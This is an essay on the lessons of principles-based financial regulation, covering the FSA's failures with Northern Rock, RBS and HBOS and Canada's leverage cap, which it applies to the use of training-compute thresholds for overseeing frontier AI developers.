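# Lessons from the Failures of Principles-Based Financial Regulation for Frontier AI Oversight

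## Rules, principles and size tiers in regulation

Lawmakers and regulators have long disagreed about how detailed financial regulation should be. Under rules-based regulation, the regulator specifies in advance which conduct it requires or forbids. Under principles-based regulation, the regulator sets broad duties or outcomes and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. Several regulators favoured principles in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, most prominently Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). After the crisis, lawmakers relied more on size tiers, which add duties as a bank grows. Lawmakers now face similar choices over frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable.

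*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between rules and principles by comparing a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". A driver can check the limit against the speedometer, and a police officer can check it with a camera. Under the duty, the driver has to judge what is reasonable for the weather and the traffic, and a court may later disagree. But the limit also penalises a careful driver doing 75 on an empty road and permits a reckless one to do 65 in fog. Lawyers call the first error over-inclusion and the second under-inclusion. Most real regimes combine the two approaches, with firm numbers for some requirements and general duties for others.

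### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost and timing. A "standard" is the usual legal word for a general duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed. Officials decide what a rule demands before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard demands afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out a safe speed and write it down. Standards tend to cost more to use, because every driver has to interpret the duty and every court has to apply it afresh.

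Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends on how often the conduct recurs. If the rule costs an extra W to write, and each use saves s compared with interpreting a standard, the rule is cheaper over n occasions when n × s is greater than W. A rule that cost an extra £1 million to write and saved £100 per use would pay for itself after 10,000 occasions. A country's motorists apply a driving rule that many times within minutes. But if one bank tries an odd trading strategy once, a regulator that had researched a rule for it in advance would have wasted money.

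People are also more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so conduct tends to follow a published rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided only after the act. Kaplow treated the choice between rules and standards separately from the question of how detailed the law should be. Legislators can write a crude rule, with one speed limit for every road, or an elaborate one that varies with the road, the vehicle and the weather. Much of the over-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from crudeness, and drafters can reduce it if they are willing to accept the extra complexity.

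### Principles in practice

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), written by the legal scholar Julia Black while the FSA was still promoting its approach, separates the rules a regulator writes from how its officials apply them. A regulator can write general duties and enforce them like a checklist. It can also write detailed rules and apply them flexibly, by discussing their purpose with firms, judging outcomes and inspecting firms' internal controls. In British Columbia, legislators passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the province's regulator changed its methods anyway. The FSA had both eleven Principles for Businesses and a handbook of several thousand pages. Supervision, the continuing examination of a firm by a regulator, is thus a separate activity from writing rules, and a regime can be strict in one and lax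 in the other.

Black's best evidence for principles-based regulation is a case against Citigroup. Five traders in the bank's London office built a program that sent sell orders across several European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule forbade the strategy because no rule-maker had imagined it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million of profit, relying only on two principles, one about due care and one about organisation and risk management.

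Against this, Black set seven paradoxes, most of them cases in which an advantage of principles can turn into its opposite:

- *Interpretation.* General words acquire precise meanings that outsiders may not know. The rules of London's junior stock market named no minimum share of a company to offer to the public, but the exchange worked to a rule of thumb of 10%.
- *Communication.* Plain language helps managers understand their duties. Yet the FSA explained its fairness principle in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new one for hints.
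- *Compliance.* Firms are free to find their own methods, but a firm unsure what the regulator will accept tends to play safe or buy the same system from the same consultants as its rivals.
- *Enforcement.* Principles need penalties behind them, and too many penalties destroy them.
- *Internal management.* Principles give a compliance department more influence if it is already strong, and overload it if it is weak. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle.
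- *Ethics.* A duty to act fairly invites moral judgement. But a firm that has to estimate whether the regulator will share its reading may start to treat a breach as one more risk to price.
- *Trust.* Principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, and they cannot work without it.

A firm under a general duty risks guessing wrong about what the duty requires. If the regulator punishes every wrong guess, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the system will become rules-based in practice. If it punishes nobody, firms can backslide, as critics of the approach warn. Black proposes that officials negotiate first, then impose increasingly heavy sanctions on a firm that still fails to deliver. The threat of sanctions has to be credible, which depends partly on political support. Officials without that support tend to retreat, particularly when a firm complains that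 they watched the same conduct for years and never objected. Vague duties also give a stubborn firm more to argue about. It can dispute what "a safe system of work" requires for much longer than it can dispute a rule that sets the size of a fire door.

Escalation works only if the firm trusts the regulator not to punish an honest reading after the fact, and the regulator trusts the firm to use its freedom to meet the purpose of the duty rather than do the least it can get away with. This is difficult for any new regime, in which neither side has a record to go on. Black did not think that detailed rules were the solution. Critics had accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement under a detailed rulebook, and weak compliance departments exist under both systems. Black drew mainly on the practice of a single regulator, so the paradoxes are better read as a list of places where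 principles can fail than as measured effects.

### Size tiers

A regulator has to decide which firms its requirements apply to, whether it writes rules or principles. A proportionality tier is a class of firms or products that carries heavier or lighter duties according to size or presumed risk. A threshold is the number at which a firm or product moves into another tier. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a report for the US Congress, traces such tiers to the National Banking Act of 1864, under which most national banks needed $100,000 of initial capital but those in cities of more than 50,000 people needed $200,000. By 2021, US bank thresholds ranged from $48 million to $700 billion in assets. Reaching the $10 billion threshold alone could subject a bank to limits on trading for its own profit, a cap on debit-card fees and checks by a second federal agency on its treatment of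 consumers.

Regulators give two main reasons for tiers. The failure of a very large bank can bring down others, which the failure of a small one rarely does. Compliance also has economies of scale, so a new regulation is a much greater burden for a bank with 20 staff that must hire an accountant than for a bank with whole departments of them. But small firms that all make the same mistake can do as much damage as a big one. More than 1,000 institutions, most of them small, failed in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion by one estimate.

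Total assets serve as a proxy for risk because larger banks tend to do more complex trading and hold less capital against losses. The measure is useful because it is public and hard to dispute, but it does not reliably show what a bank does. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US deposits, uses several tests to identify "community banks" that take local deposits and make ordinary loans. At the end of 2020, it counted 284 community banks above its basic size line of $1.74 billion in assets, including one with almost $23 billion. Another 52 banks were below the line but did not qualify as community banks.

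A single numerical threshold also gives firms a reason to adjust their size around it. Labonte and Perkins imagine a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would serve its customers best at $10.1 billion but doesn't grow because new duties start at $10 billion. A bank may instead buy a competitor to move far above the threshold, so that the savings from greater size cover the cost of the new duties. By their count, 160 banks were within 5% below one of the thresholds they studied at the end of 2020, and 128 were within 5% above. This is weak evidence that banks adjust their size to thresholds, because small banks outnumber large ones and some surplus below almost any threshold would appear without regulation. Labonte and Perkins also allow for other explanations.

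A firm can stay in a lighter tier by holding back growth or through regulatory arbitrage, which means changing its legal form, location or regulator to face lighter duties for the same activity. Lawmakers can make a tier track risk more closely by adding criteria, such as exempting a bank above $10 billion if it trades little and holds plenty of capital. But a bank can rearrange itself to meet each added criterion, so a tier that fits the risk better may also be easier to game.

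### Regulatory capture

The discussion so far has assumed a regulator that tries to serve the public but finds it difficult. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) analysed regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article.

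This happens because firms are better organised than their customers. A rule that costs each of ten million customers £5 may be worth £10 million to each of five firms. The customers barely notice, while the firms have strong reason to lobby, fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs afterwards. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a compact group can act together much more easily than a scattered one, according to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

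Few would now defend the thesis in its full form. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with that famous line as the main example. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A regulation may do real good and still favour big firms over small ones, because big firms can bear its fixed costs more easily. One of Peltzman's examples is the safety and efficacy testing of new drugs. Another is the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, which he blames for the exit of many smaller banks. On this view, large firms' gains from a regulation are poor evidence of capture.

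In Stigler's account, politicians respond to votes, money and jobs. Later writers added capture by shared outlook, often called cognitive or cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does because they trained in the same subjects, admire the same people and hear the industry's arguments every day. This kind of capture requires no bribe or job offer, and it is much harder to prove, since officials may share a belief with bankers simply because most experts hold it. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, notes that independent academic economists, as well as self-interested traders, believed before the crisis that markets correct themselves. Principles leave more room for a shared outlook to influence regulation, because officials and firms settle the meaning of a principle in conversation. Black observes that consultants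 often join those conversations and consumers rarely do.

### Training compute and the turn to finance

AI legislators have looked for a number that could do the job that total assets do in banking, and most have settled on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation needs only two quantities: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

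training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Legal duties apply above certain amounts of training compute, and this model falls between the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

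A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and so knows in advance which duties will apply. Dangerous capabilities are harder to use as a trigger for duties because they can emerge unexpectedly during training. But compute, as Schuett and colleagues put it, is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. They would use compute as a first filter to identify the models that need a full risk assessment.

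Writers on AI policy turn to finance largely because its regulators have worked for decades under two conditions that AI regulators now face. Products change faster than officials can write rules for them, as the Citigroup trades did, and the firm usually knows more than the regulator about what it has built and how it might fail. In nuclear power, another common comparison, regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first. Where the firm knows more, a principle is appealing because it makes the party best able to find the right conduct responsible for finding it. But it also lets that party interpret the principle in its own favour. Schuett and colleagues, who would begin frontier AI regulation with principles, assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they make close outside oversight a condition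 of the plan.

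## Northern Rock and Britain's principles-based regulator

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated almost all of British finance, from the largest banks to tens of thousands of small firms that sold financial products to the public. It wrote rules and supervised the firms that had to follow them. Its prudential regulation covered whether a firm could survive losses or a loss of funding, and its conduct regulation covered how the firm treated its customers. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank based in Newcastle, ran out of funding in September 2007. People have argued ever since about whether the FSA's principles were at fault or its officials had not watched the bank closely enough.

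### How the FSA worked

The FSA's Principles for Businesses required firms to keep adequate financial resources and to deal openly with their regulators. The principles had the legal status of rules, so the FSA could punish a breach directly, as it did with Citigroup. In 2006 the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, described the mixture of principles and a detailed handbook as "an unhappy alliance", and the FSA set out to rely more on the principles. In its April 2007 statement, *Principles-based regulation*, the FSA promised to move away from prescriptive rules, concentrate on the outcomes it wanted, and let senior managers judge how to achieve them.

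The statement also offered firms a reward, the "regulatory dividend", which the FSA had introduced the year before. A well-run firm that dealt openly with the FSA could expect lower capital requirements, less frequent risk assessments and more reliance on its own managers. The FSA later rejected the idea in its report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), because the dividend rewarded firms for cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum.

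The FSA decided how closely to watch each firm by scoring its risk. It multiplied the harm a problem at the firm could cause, which it called impact, by the probability of the problem occurring. Officials estimated impact mainly from figures the firm reported, and probability by looking at the risks in its business and then at the quality of its managers and controls. They repeated this review, known as ARROW, at intervals of up to a few years. Each review produced a letter to the firm and usually a "risk mitigation programme", a list of things the firm had to put right. Between reviews, supervisors of high-impact firms were supposed to hold a planned series of meetings with senior managers, called "close and continuous" supervision. A separate department checked firms' regular returns on capital and liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time) and alerted the supervisors only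 if something looked wrong.

Supervisors did not think it was their job to challenge a bank's strategy. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, explained why in the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009). Officials had believed that markets largely correct themselves and that a bank's board could judge the risks of its business better than a regulator could. They therefore concentrated on organisation, systems and reporting procedures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which replaced the FSA, gave another reason in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). The FSA had worried that people would accuse it of acting as a "shadow director" if it criticised a business model.

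Politicians encouraged this restraint. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised no inspection, form or request for information without justification, and called the result "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed FSA supervision was holding back innovation. Callum McCarthy, then the FSA's chairman, replied with a letter assuring him that the FSA was proportionate, and pointed out that its team supervising HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world, had only six people. The FSA later called this staffing severely deficient.

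The FSA's board paid little attention to bank soundness. Between January 2006 and July 2007, it discussed 61 major topics, one of which related to prudential risks at banks. Over the same period, the managing director responsible for the big retail banks reported 229 items to the board, and five concerned such risks. The board spent most of its time on conduct, which is understandable after a series of scandals in which firms had sold people unsuitable pensions, mortgage endowments and other products.

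### The bank and its funding

Northern Rock was once a building society, a type of mutual lender that takes savings from its members and lends them out as mortgages. After it became a bank, it kept making mortgage loans but raised most of the money elsewhere. At the end of 2006, its retail and other deposits came to only 31% of its lending. About 40% of its funding came from securitisation, in which the bank bundled mortgages and sold investors bonds to be repaid from the borrowers' mortgage payments. Other wholesale borrowing, from banks and investors rather than savers, provided a further 24%, and covered bonds, a type of mortgage-backed bond, provided 6%.

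Wholesale loans and bond sales allowed Northern Rock to grow much faster than it could have on branch deposits, and it became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. But mortgages last for decades and some of the wholesale loans came due within months, so the bank had to keep replacing them and selling new bonds. If investors stopped buying, it would run short of cash even if every borrower paid on time.

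In February 2006 an FSA panel reviewed the risks at Northern Rock and lengthened the gap between major reviews of the bank from two years to three. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, the papers that supervisors gave the panel met the FSA's requirements, but those requirements did not include any serious financial analysis. The panel therefore did not see how the bank's growth targets, thin margins and dependence on wholesale markets compared with those of its rivals. One of the few matters it flagged for continuing attention was the finance director's approaching retirement. Accountancy Age's *FSA to consider Rock lessons* reported that Hector Sants, who succeeded Tiner in July 2007, later admitted that three years was far too long.

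The FSA's next big decision about the bank concerned its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, a bank could set part of its capital requirement using an internal model, its own method of measuring risk, if its regulator approved the model. The FSA approved Northern Rock's application on 29 June 2007. *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), a blog post, quotes the results published on 25 July, in which the bank told shareholders that the benefits of Basel II enabled it to raise its interim dividend by 30%. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported that the bank also planned to buy back shares, even as it repeated a warning that higher interest rates would hold back its profits.

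Northern Rock's immediate problem was a shortage of cash, and the capital requirement did not measure how quickly the bank could lose its funding. The larger dividend did not cause the run, though its timing looks bad because it left the bank with less money to absorb losses.

### The run

In August 2007, losses on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records, made banks and investors around the world wary of lending to each other. Northern Rock could no longer raise enough money and turned to the Bank of England for emergency support. The Bank said it provided this support because Northern Rock had difficulty obtaining longer-term funding and selling securitised mortgages, on which it was "particularly reliant".

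The BBC broke the news of the loan at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September 2007, before the authorities had settled the terms. They announced it at 7 am the next day. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008), by then it was too late to present the loan calmly, and long queues formed outside some branches. The bank's website crashed. Savers had good reason to queue, because the deposit protection scheme left even small depositors to bear part of any loss. They withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). On Monday 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee retail deposits. It later extended the guarantee to other creditors, and the arrangements eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

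The run on Northern Rock was the first on the retail deposits of a British bank since Victorian times. The Treasury Committee held the bank's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties and called their business model reckless. It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to prevent the bank from posing a risk to the wider system. The committee criticised the Treasury and the Bank of England too. All three authorities had taken days over a rescue they should have completed in hours, and nobody was clearly in charge. The badly handled rescue therefore caused some of the damage on 14 September, whatever the quality of supervision beforehand.

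### The internal audit

Sants had asked the FSA's internal auditors to investigate in October 2007. When the FSA published a summary in March 2008, it listed four failings:

- Supervisors had too little contact with the bank and did not press its managers about how changing markets exposed its business model.
- Their line managers did not properly review the quality and intensity of the supervision.
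- The FSA assigned too few resources directly to the bank.
- The FSA did not make sure that supervisors used all the information it already had about the bank's risks.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reported that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. In the same part of 2007, supervisors held an average of 43 meetings with each of the five largest retail banks. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, so the FSA had no formal list of problems for the bank to fix.

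The people responsible for supervising Northern Rock also knew little about banks like it. Until June 2006 the bank belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and was placed with other deposit-taking banks only in February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it in turn, and The CFO notes that none of them met its senior management during the period. The team's manager and lead associate stayed the same, so turnover was a problem mainly at the more senior level. The auditors also found no formal records of key meetings, contrary to the FSA's standard practice.

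The auditors concluded that the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock was at the extreme end of the cases they compared and did not reflect how it usually supervised high-impact firms. On this reading, the FSA had a sound system but had failed to apply it. The FSA's board therefore reaffirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation", and added that acceptable supervision might well not have changed the outcome. Sants thought it was impossible to judge whether it would have.

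Some bankers thought the FSA had apologised too much. *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in London, records a meeting with executives of several leading British banks two days after the audit appeared. The executives suspected that Sants, who was new to the job, wanted a clean slate. But they also thought the system itself had failed, because it had not moved Northern Rock up the risk scale as its mortgage book grew. The executives had an interest in how their regulator explained itself, but two larger failures supported their argument about the system.

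### RBS and HBOS

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion of capital into it. The FSA's investigators looked for lapses like those at Northern Rock and found few. With one exception, over confirming the bank's capital position in March 2008, the supervisors had done roughly what their superiors expected. The FSA concluded that its supervisory approach itself was deficient.

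Part of the deficiency was a shortage of staff. In a Commons debate on the report, the MP Stewart Hosie said that in October 2007 the FSA had "four and a half staff" on RBS, four team members and half a manager (Hansard, *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)*, 2011). RBS was then taking part in the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which contributed heavily to RBS's failure. The FSA had granted RBS a regulatory dividend in both 2006 and 2007. Its scoring system rated none of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008, eight months after the run on Northern Rock.

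HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, needed emergency funding from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008. It had lent heavily on commercial property and borrowed much of its money on wholesale markets. The FCA and PRA found that the FSA team supervising HBOS was about the usual size for the FSA, but its manager changed three times in the period they reviewed, which made it harder to notice patterns. In late 2005, to save resources, senior officials told supervisors to concentrate on the most important risks. The team removed several items from the bank's risk mitigation programme and relied more on the bank's assurances that it had dealt with them.

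Before the crisis, the FSA's supervisors had identified the risks in HBOS's property lending, its dependence on wholesale funding and its weak controls over rapid growth abroad. They did not follow these up forcefully, partly because they regarded the bank as open and cooperative. The FCA and PRA thought that a more sceptical and interventionist team could have produced a different outcome. That team would have needed many more resources and the support of the FSA's leaders, both of which seem unlikely given the political pressure of those years.

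HBOS also raises the question of regulatory capture, because James Crosby, its chief executive until July 2006, sat on the FSA's board for much of the period. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he had exercised undue influence over the bank's supervision. Capture through a shared outlook is more plausible, because FSA board members tended to share the industry's belief that financial innovation had made the system safer. But this shared belief is weak evidence of capture, since International Monetary Fund staff had made the same argument in 2006 and many central bankers agreed.

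### Principles or thin supervision?

The most quoted verdict on the FSA's philosophy came from Sants, who said in a speech on 12 March 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Longer extracts in Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change*, a law firm's client note, show that his argument was more limited than the repudiation many people took it for. Sants still thought most people in the markets were decent. He said that nobody could regulate on principles alone, that prudential regulation in particular needed rules, and that the FSA should go on judging firms by the consequences of their decisions. He wanted to call this "outcomes-focused regulation" and to back it with much more intrusive supervision.

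The FSA's board, by contrast, had blamed poor execution in 2008. The Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford also defended principles-based regulation after the crisis, provided that regulators have enough staff, expertise and information to stand up to the industry. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) welcomed the audit but maintained that the people who run a company are primarily responsible for it.

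The existence of detailed rules is the strongest evidence against blaming the principles alone. Turner pointed out that the FSA had always had "a clear set of rules", and capital was among the most heavily specified subjects in banking. These rules failed badly, because a supervisor who enforced every one of them would still have passed both HBOS and RBS. HBOS reported capital well above the regulatory minimum in mid-2007, and the FCA and PRA found no evidence that it breached the requirement before it collapsed. At the end of that year it had £1 of shareholders' equity for every £30 of assets. By the stricter definitions that regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS had core capital of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The later standard would have required a bank like it to hold at least 9.5%.

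The detailed rules may even have done some harm. Turner acknowledged that implementing Basel II had occupied many skilled staff at the FSA and the banks and drawn attention away from liquidity. In a later report, *Banking Crisis*, the Treasury Committee also suggested that the capital rules had distracted leading experts. The committee wanted simpler requirements that left less to supervisors' discretion, including a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital without relying on estimates of each asset's risk.

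A tighter rule might have mattered most for liquidity. No international or European agreement set a numerical liquidity standard at the time, but the FSA could have strengthened its own requirements. Its senior managers had deliberately made liquidity a low priority. A strict limit on short-term wholesale funding would have constrained Northern Rock directly, even with little contact from its supervisor. This supports the use of rules, provided they address the right risk.

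The dates also make it hard to blame the move to principles for the Northern Rock decisions. The panel lengthened the gap between reviews in February 2006, before the FSA introduced the regulatory dividend and more than a year before the April 2007 statement. The longer gap came from the risk-scoring system, and a regulator with a wholly detailed rulebook could have used the same system and made the same mistake. The FSA's main example of regulating through principles was its campaign for treating customers fairly, which concerned conduct. But the principles themselves and the deference to management predated the move.

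Thin supervision is also only a partial explanation. For the Turner Review, FSA staff compared Britain with the United States, Spain and Canada. The United States and Spain supervised banks more intensively than Britain and in some ways relied more on rules. A bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 on-site examiners from one American agency and others from two more. Canada's approach was closer to Britain's, with far fewer supervisors per bank. American banks failed anyway, while Spain and Canada had come through relatively well by March 2009. Turner suspected that specific requirements had helped them: Spain made banks set aside more in good years against losses, and Canada had a leverage limit and strict mortgage insurance. Four countries are too few to settle much, and Turner was writing early in the crisis, but the comparison counts against any simple claim that more supervisors or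 more rules would have kept the banks safe.

Of the three British failures, poor execution fully accounts for none but best explains Northern Rock, where supervisors fell far below the FSA's own standards. It explains HBOS only partly and RBS poorly, since RBS's supervisors largely met those standards. So the board was wrong in 2008 to treat the problem as a lapse at one bank. The standards themselves were flawed, mainly because they provided too few supervisors and expected them to trust management. A regulator can write principles without making either choice, but the FSA tied them together by offering lighter supervision, under the regulatory dividend, as one of the benefits of a principles-based system. Black's warning that principles depend on a credible threat of sanctions applies here, because a firm has little to fear from a regulator that has promised to check on it less often.

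Bad management helps to explain why Northern Rock and HBOS failed before their rivals did. Northern Rock's directors chose how to fund it, and only one of the twelve non-executive directors who served at HBOS during the period under review had a background in banking. But bad management cannot excuse the regulator, because governments supervise banks so that the public does not have to rely on their directors' judgement.

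The principles themselves look weakest in the aftermath of the RBS failure. The bank had joined the takeover of ABN AMRO after examining little more than "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from the target. The FSA's lawyers nevertheless advised that a case over this would have almost no chance of success. The general duties that had worked against Citigroup were not enough here, because the lawyers could not show that RBS had acted unreasonably. No code or standard existed for how much checking a buyer should do, and other companies had done as little in contested takeovers. RBS had also not needed the FSA's approval for the bid. MPs later asked for an explicit approval requirement for major bank acquisitions, according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*.

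In the same inquiry, the MPs condemned the FSA's "failed culture of box-ticking". The FSA was known for its principles, but the criticism fits Turner's account of supervisors who checked that a bank had committees and reporting lines without asking whether its business could survive. Black had warned that officials can enforce general duties like a checklist. After HBOS failed, the Treasury Committee blamed the way officials supervised and concluded that detailed rules are "no substitute for high-quality supervision", according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*.

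By March 2009 the FSA was hiring 280 more specialists and supervisors, which Sants said would increase its supervisory capacity by 30%. It also planned to assign 10 to 20 people to each major bank and to question business models directly. Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and split prudential and conduct work between the PRA and the FCA, so that a run of mis-selling scandals could no longer distract supervisors from whether banks were sound. A decade later, the FCA returned to regulating by outcomes with a broad new duty towards retail customers.

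## Canada in 2008 and Britain's Consumer Duty since 2023

Like Britain's FSA, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) relied on principles before 2008, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis. In Britain, the FCA has since tried principles again with the Consumer Duty, which covers retail customers and took effect in 2023. The Duty has a record of only three years and, unlike OSFI's approach, has not been through a banking crisis.

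### Judgement with a hard limit

The Canadian government set up OSFI in 1987, two years after two small banks in western Canada collapsed, the country's first bank failures since 1923. OSFI supervised each bank together with its investment banking business. *Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (Arjani and Paulin, 2013) describes its approach as principles-based. OSFI set out its expectations in guidance, which it could change without new legislation, and supervisors judged the main risks at each bank and how well its managers controlled them. OSFI also had legal powers to make a bank comply. Julie Dickson, who led OSFI during the crisis, compared supervisors to referees, who enforce the rule book but also talk to players and coaches about what they expect (American Banker, *Canada's Top Regulator Not Afraid to Be Assertive*).

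OSFI combined this judgement with firm numbers. Under Basel II, banks needed Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, of at least 4% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. OSFI told Canadian banks to aim for 7%. It also capped each bank's leverage:

assets-to-capital multiple = (total assets + certain off-balance-sheet items) ÷ total regulatory capital

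At the standard limit of 20, a bank with C$10 billion of capital could hold C$200 billion of assets, and a 5% loss on those assets would use up all its capital. A bank could lower its Basel requirement by rating its mortgages as safer than they were, but this did not change its assets-to-capital multiple.

*Regulatory Constraints on Bank Leverage* (Bordeleau, Crawford and Graham, 2009) traces the cap to the early 1980s, when the big banks' assets had reached about 40 times their capital. The formal limit was 30 times capital from 1982 and 20 times from 1991. OSFI adjusted it for individual banks, so a new bank might have a limit of 5, and many small ones operated at 10 to 12. From 2000, a bank in good standing could apply for a limit of up to 23 if it showed that it would use the extra room for lower-risk business. If the bank then exceeded its higher limit, OSFI lowered the limit, and the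 bank had to comply with the lower one for four consecutive quarters before OSFI would consider another increase.

The FSA's regulatory dividend had rewarded well-run banks partly with lighter scrutiny, whereas OSFI let well-run banks borrow a small, measurable amount more, with a known penalty for misusing that allowance.

The cap seems to have affected how banks behaved. From late 1992 to early 2009, the six largest banks stayed, on average, between 3.5 and 5 points below their limits. When two of them got close, their assets grew by only 0.8% a quarter, compared with 3.3% when they had more room, and their capital grew by 3.9% rather than 0.6%. The other four also raised capital faster when they were close to their limits, but their assets kept growing at about the same rate.

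Between late 2003 and autumn 2007, the assets that major British banks held for every £1 of shareholders' equity rose by £7, while their risk-weighted ratios barely changed. At Canadian banks, the rise was only C$1.20 per dollar of equity. But American commercial banks, which had a leverage limit like Canadian banks, lost heavily even though their leverage did not increase. Bordeleau and colleagues attribute this partly to securitised assets that the US measure left out.

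### Survival with public support

None of the big Canadian banks went bankrupt, needed a rescue takeover or received government capital. They still wrote down more than US$47 billion between 2007 and 2009 and, like banks elsewhere, found it much harder to borrow. The Bank of Canada lent them money, mostly for one month to a year. The government offered to buy up to C$125 billion of their insured mortgages through its housing agency, the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation, and bought about C$70 billion.

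The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, also counted loans from the US Federal Reserve and estimated that support peaked at C$114 billion in March 2009. The banks repaid all the money, but David Macdonald, who wrote the study, argued that most, if not all, of them would have been in serious difficulty without the support, as Global News reported in *Canada's big banks received $114 billion in 'bailouts'*.

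Arjani and Paulin do not count this help as a bailout, a term they use only for bankruptcies, takeovers and injections of capital. The distinction is defensible because the government already backed the insurance on those mortgages, so buying them gave the banks cash without adding much to what taxpayers could lose. But running out of cash can bring down a bank, as it did Northern Rock. Canada's banks survived with ample public funding, and nobody can say how many would have survived without it.

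### Why did Canada's banks survive?

The explanation with the best statistical support is that Canadian banks relied more on deposits. In *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?*, an IMF working paper, Huang and Ratnovski (2009) compared 72 of the largest commercial banks in rich countries. In their summary of the work, they report that three features of a bank's pre-crisis accounts explained distress fairly well: equity below 4% of assets, too few liquid assets, and heavy use of wholesale funding instead of deposits. The share of deposits was the most robust predictor. Canadian banks were in the top quarter on that measure and otherwise similar to their foreign peers.

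Arjani and Paulin reached a similar result with 78 banks, half of which had failed or needed rescue. Short-term borrowing other than deposits made up 35% of funding at the banks that got into trouble and 21% at the rest. They were surprised to find that neither leverage nor the level of regulatory capital made a statistically significant difference. This counts against the view that Canada's leverage cap protected its banks, although their measure of leverage left out off-balance-sheet business. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Equity of 4% means assets of 25 times equity, so leverage may be harmful mainly above roughly that level. A cap could then be useful even if differences below it mattered little.

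Mortgage rules are another possible explanation. Canada's federally regulated lenders had to insure any mortgage worth more than 80% of the home's value. Before the crisis, high-risk loans made up only about 5% of new mortgages in Canada, compared with more than 20% in the United States. Dickson (2010), in *Too Focused On The Rules*, added that Canadian banks could generally pursue borrowers who defaulted, and that homeowners got no tax deduction for mortgage payments.

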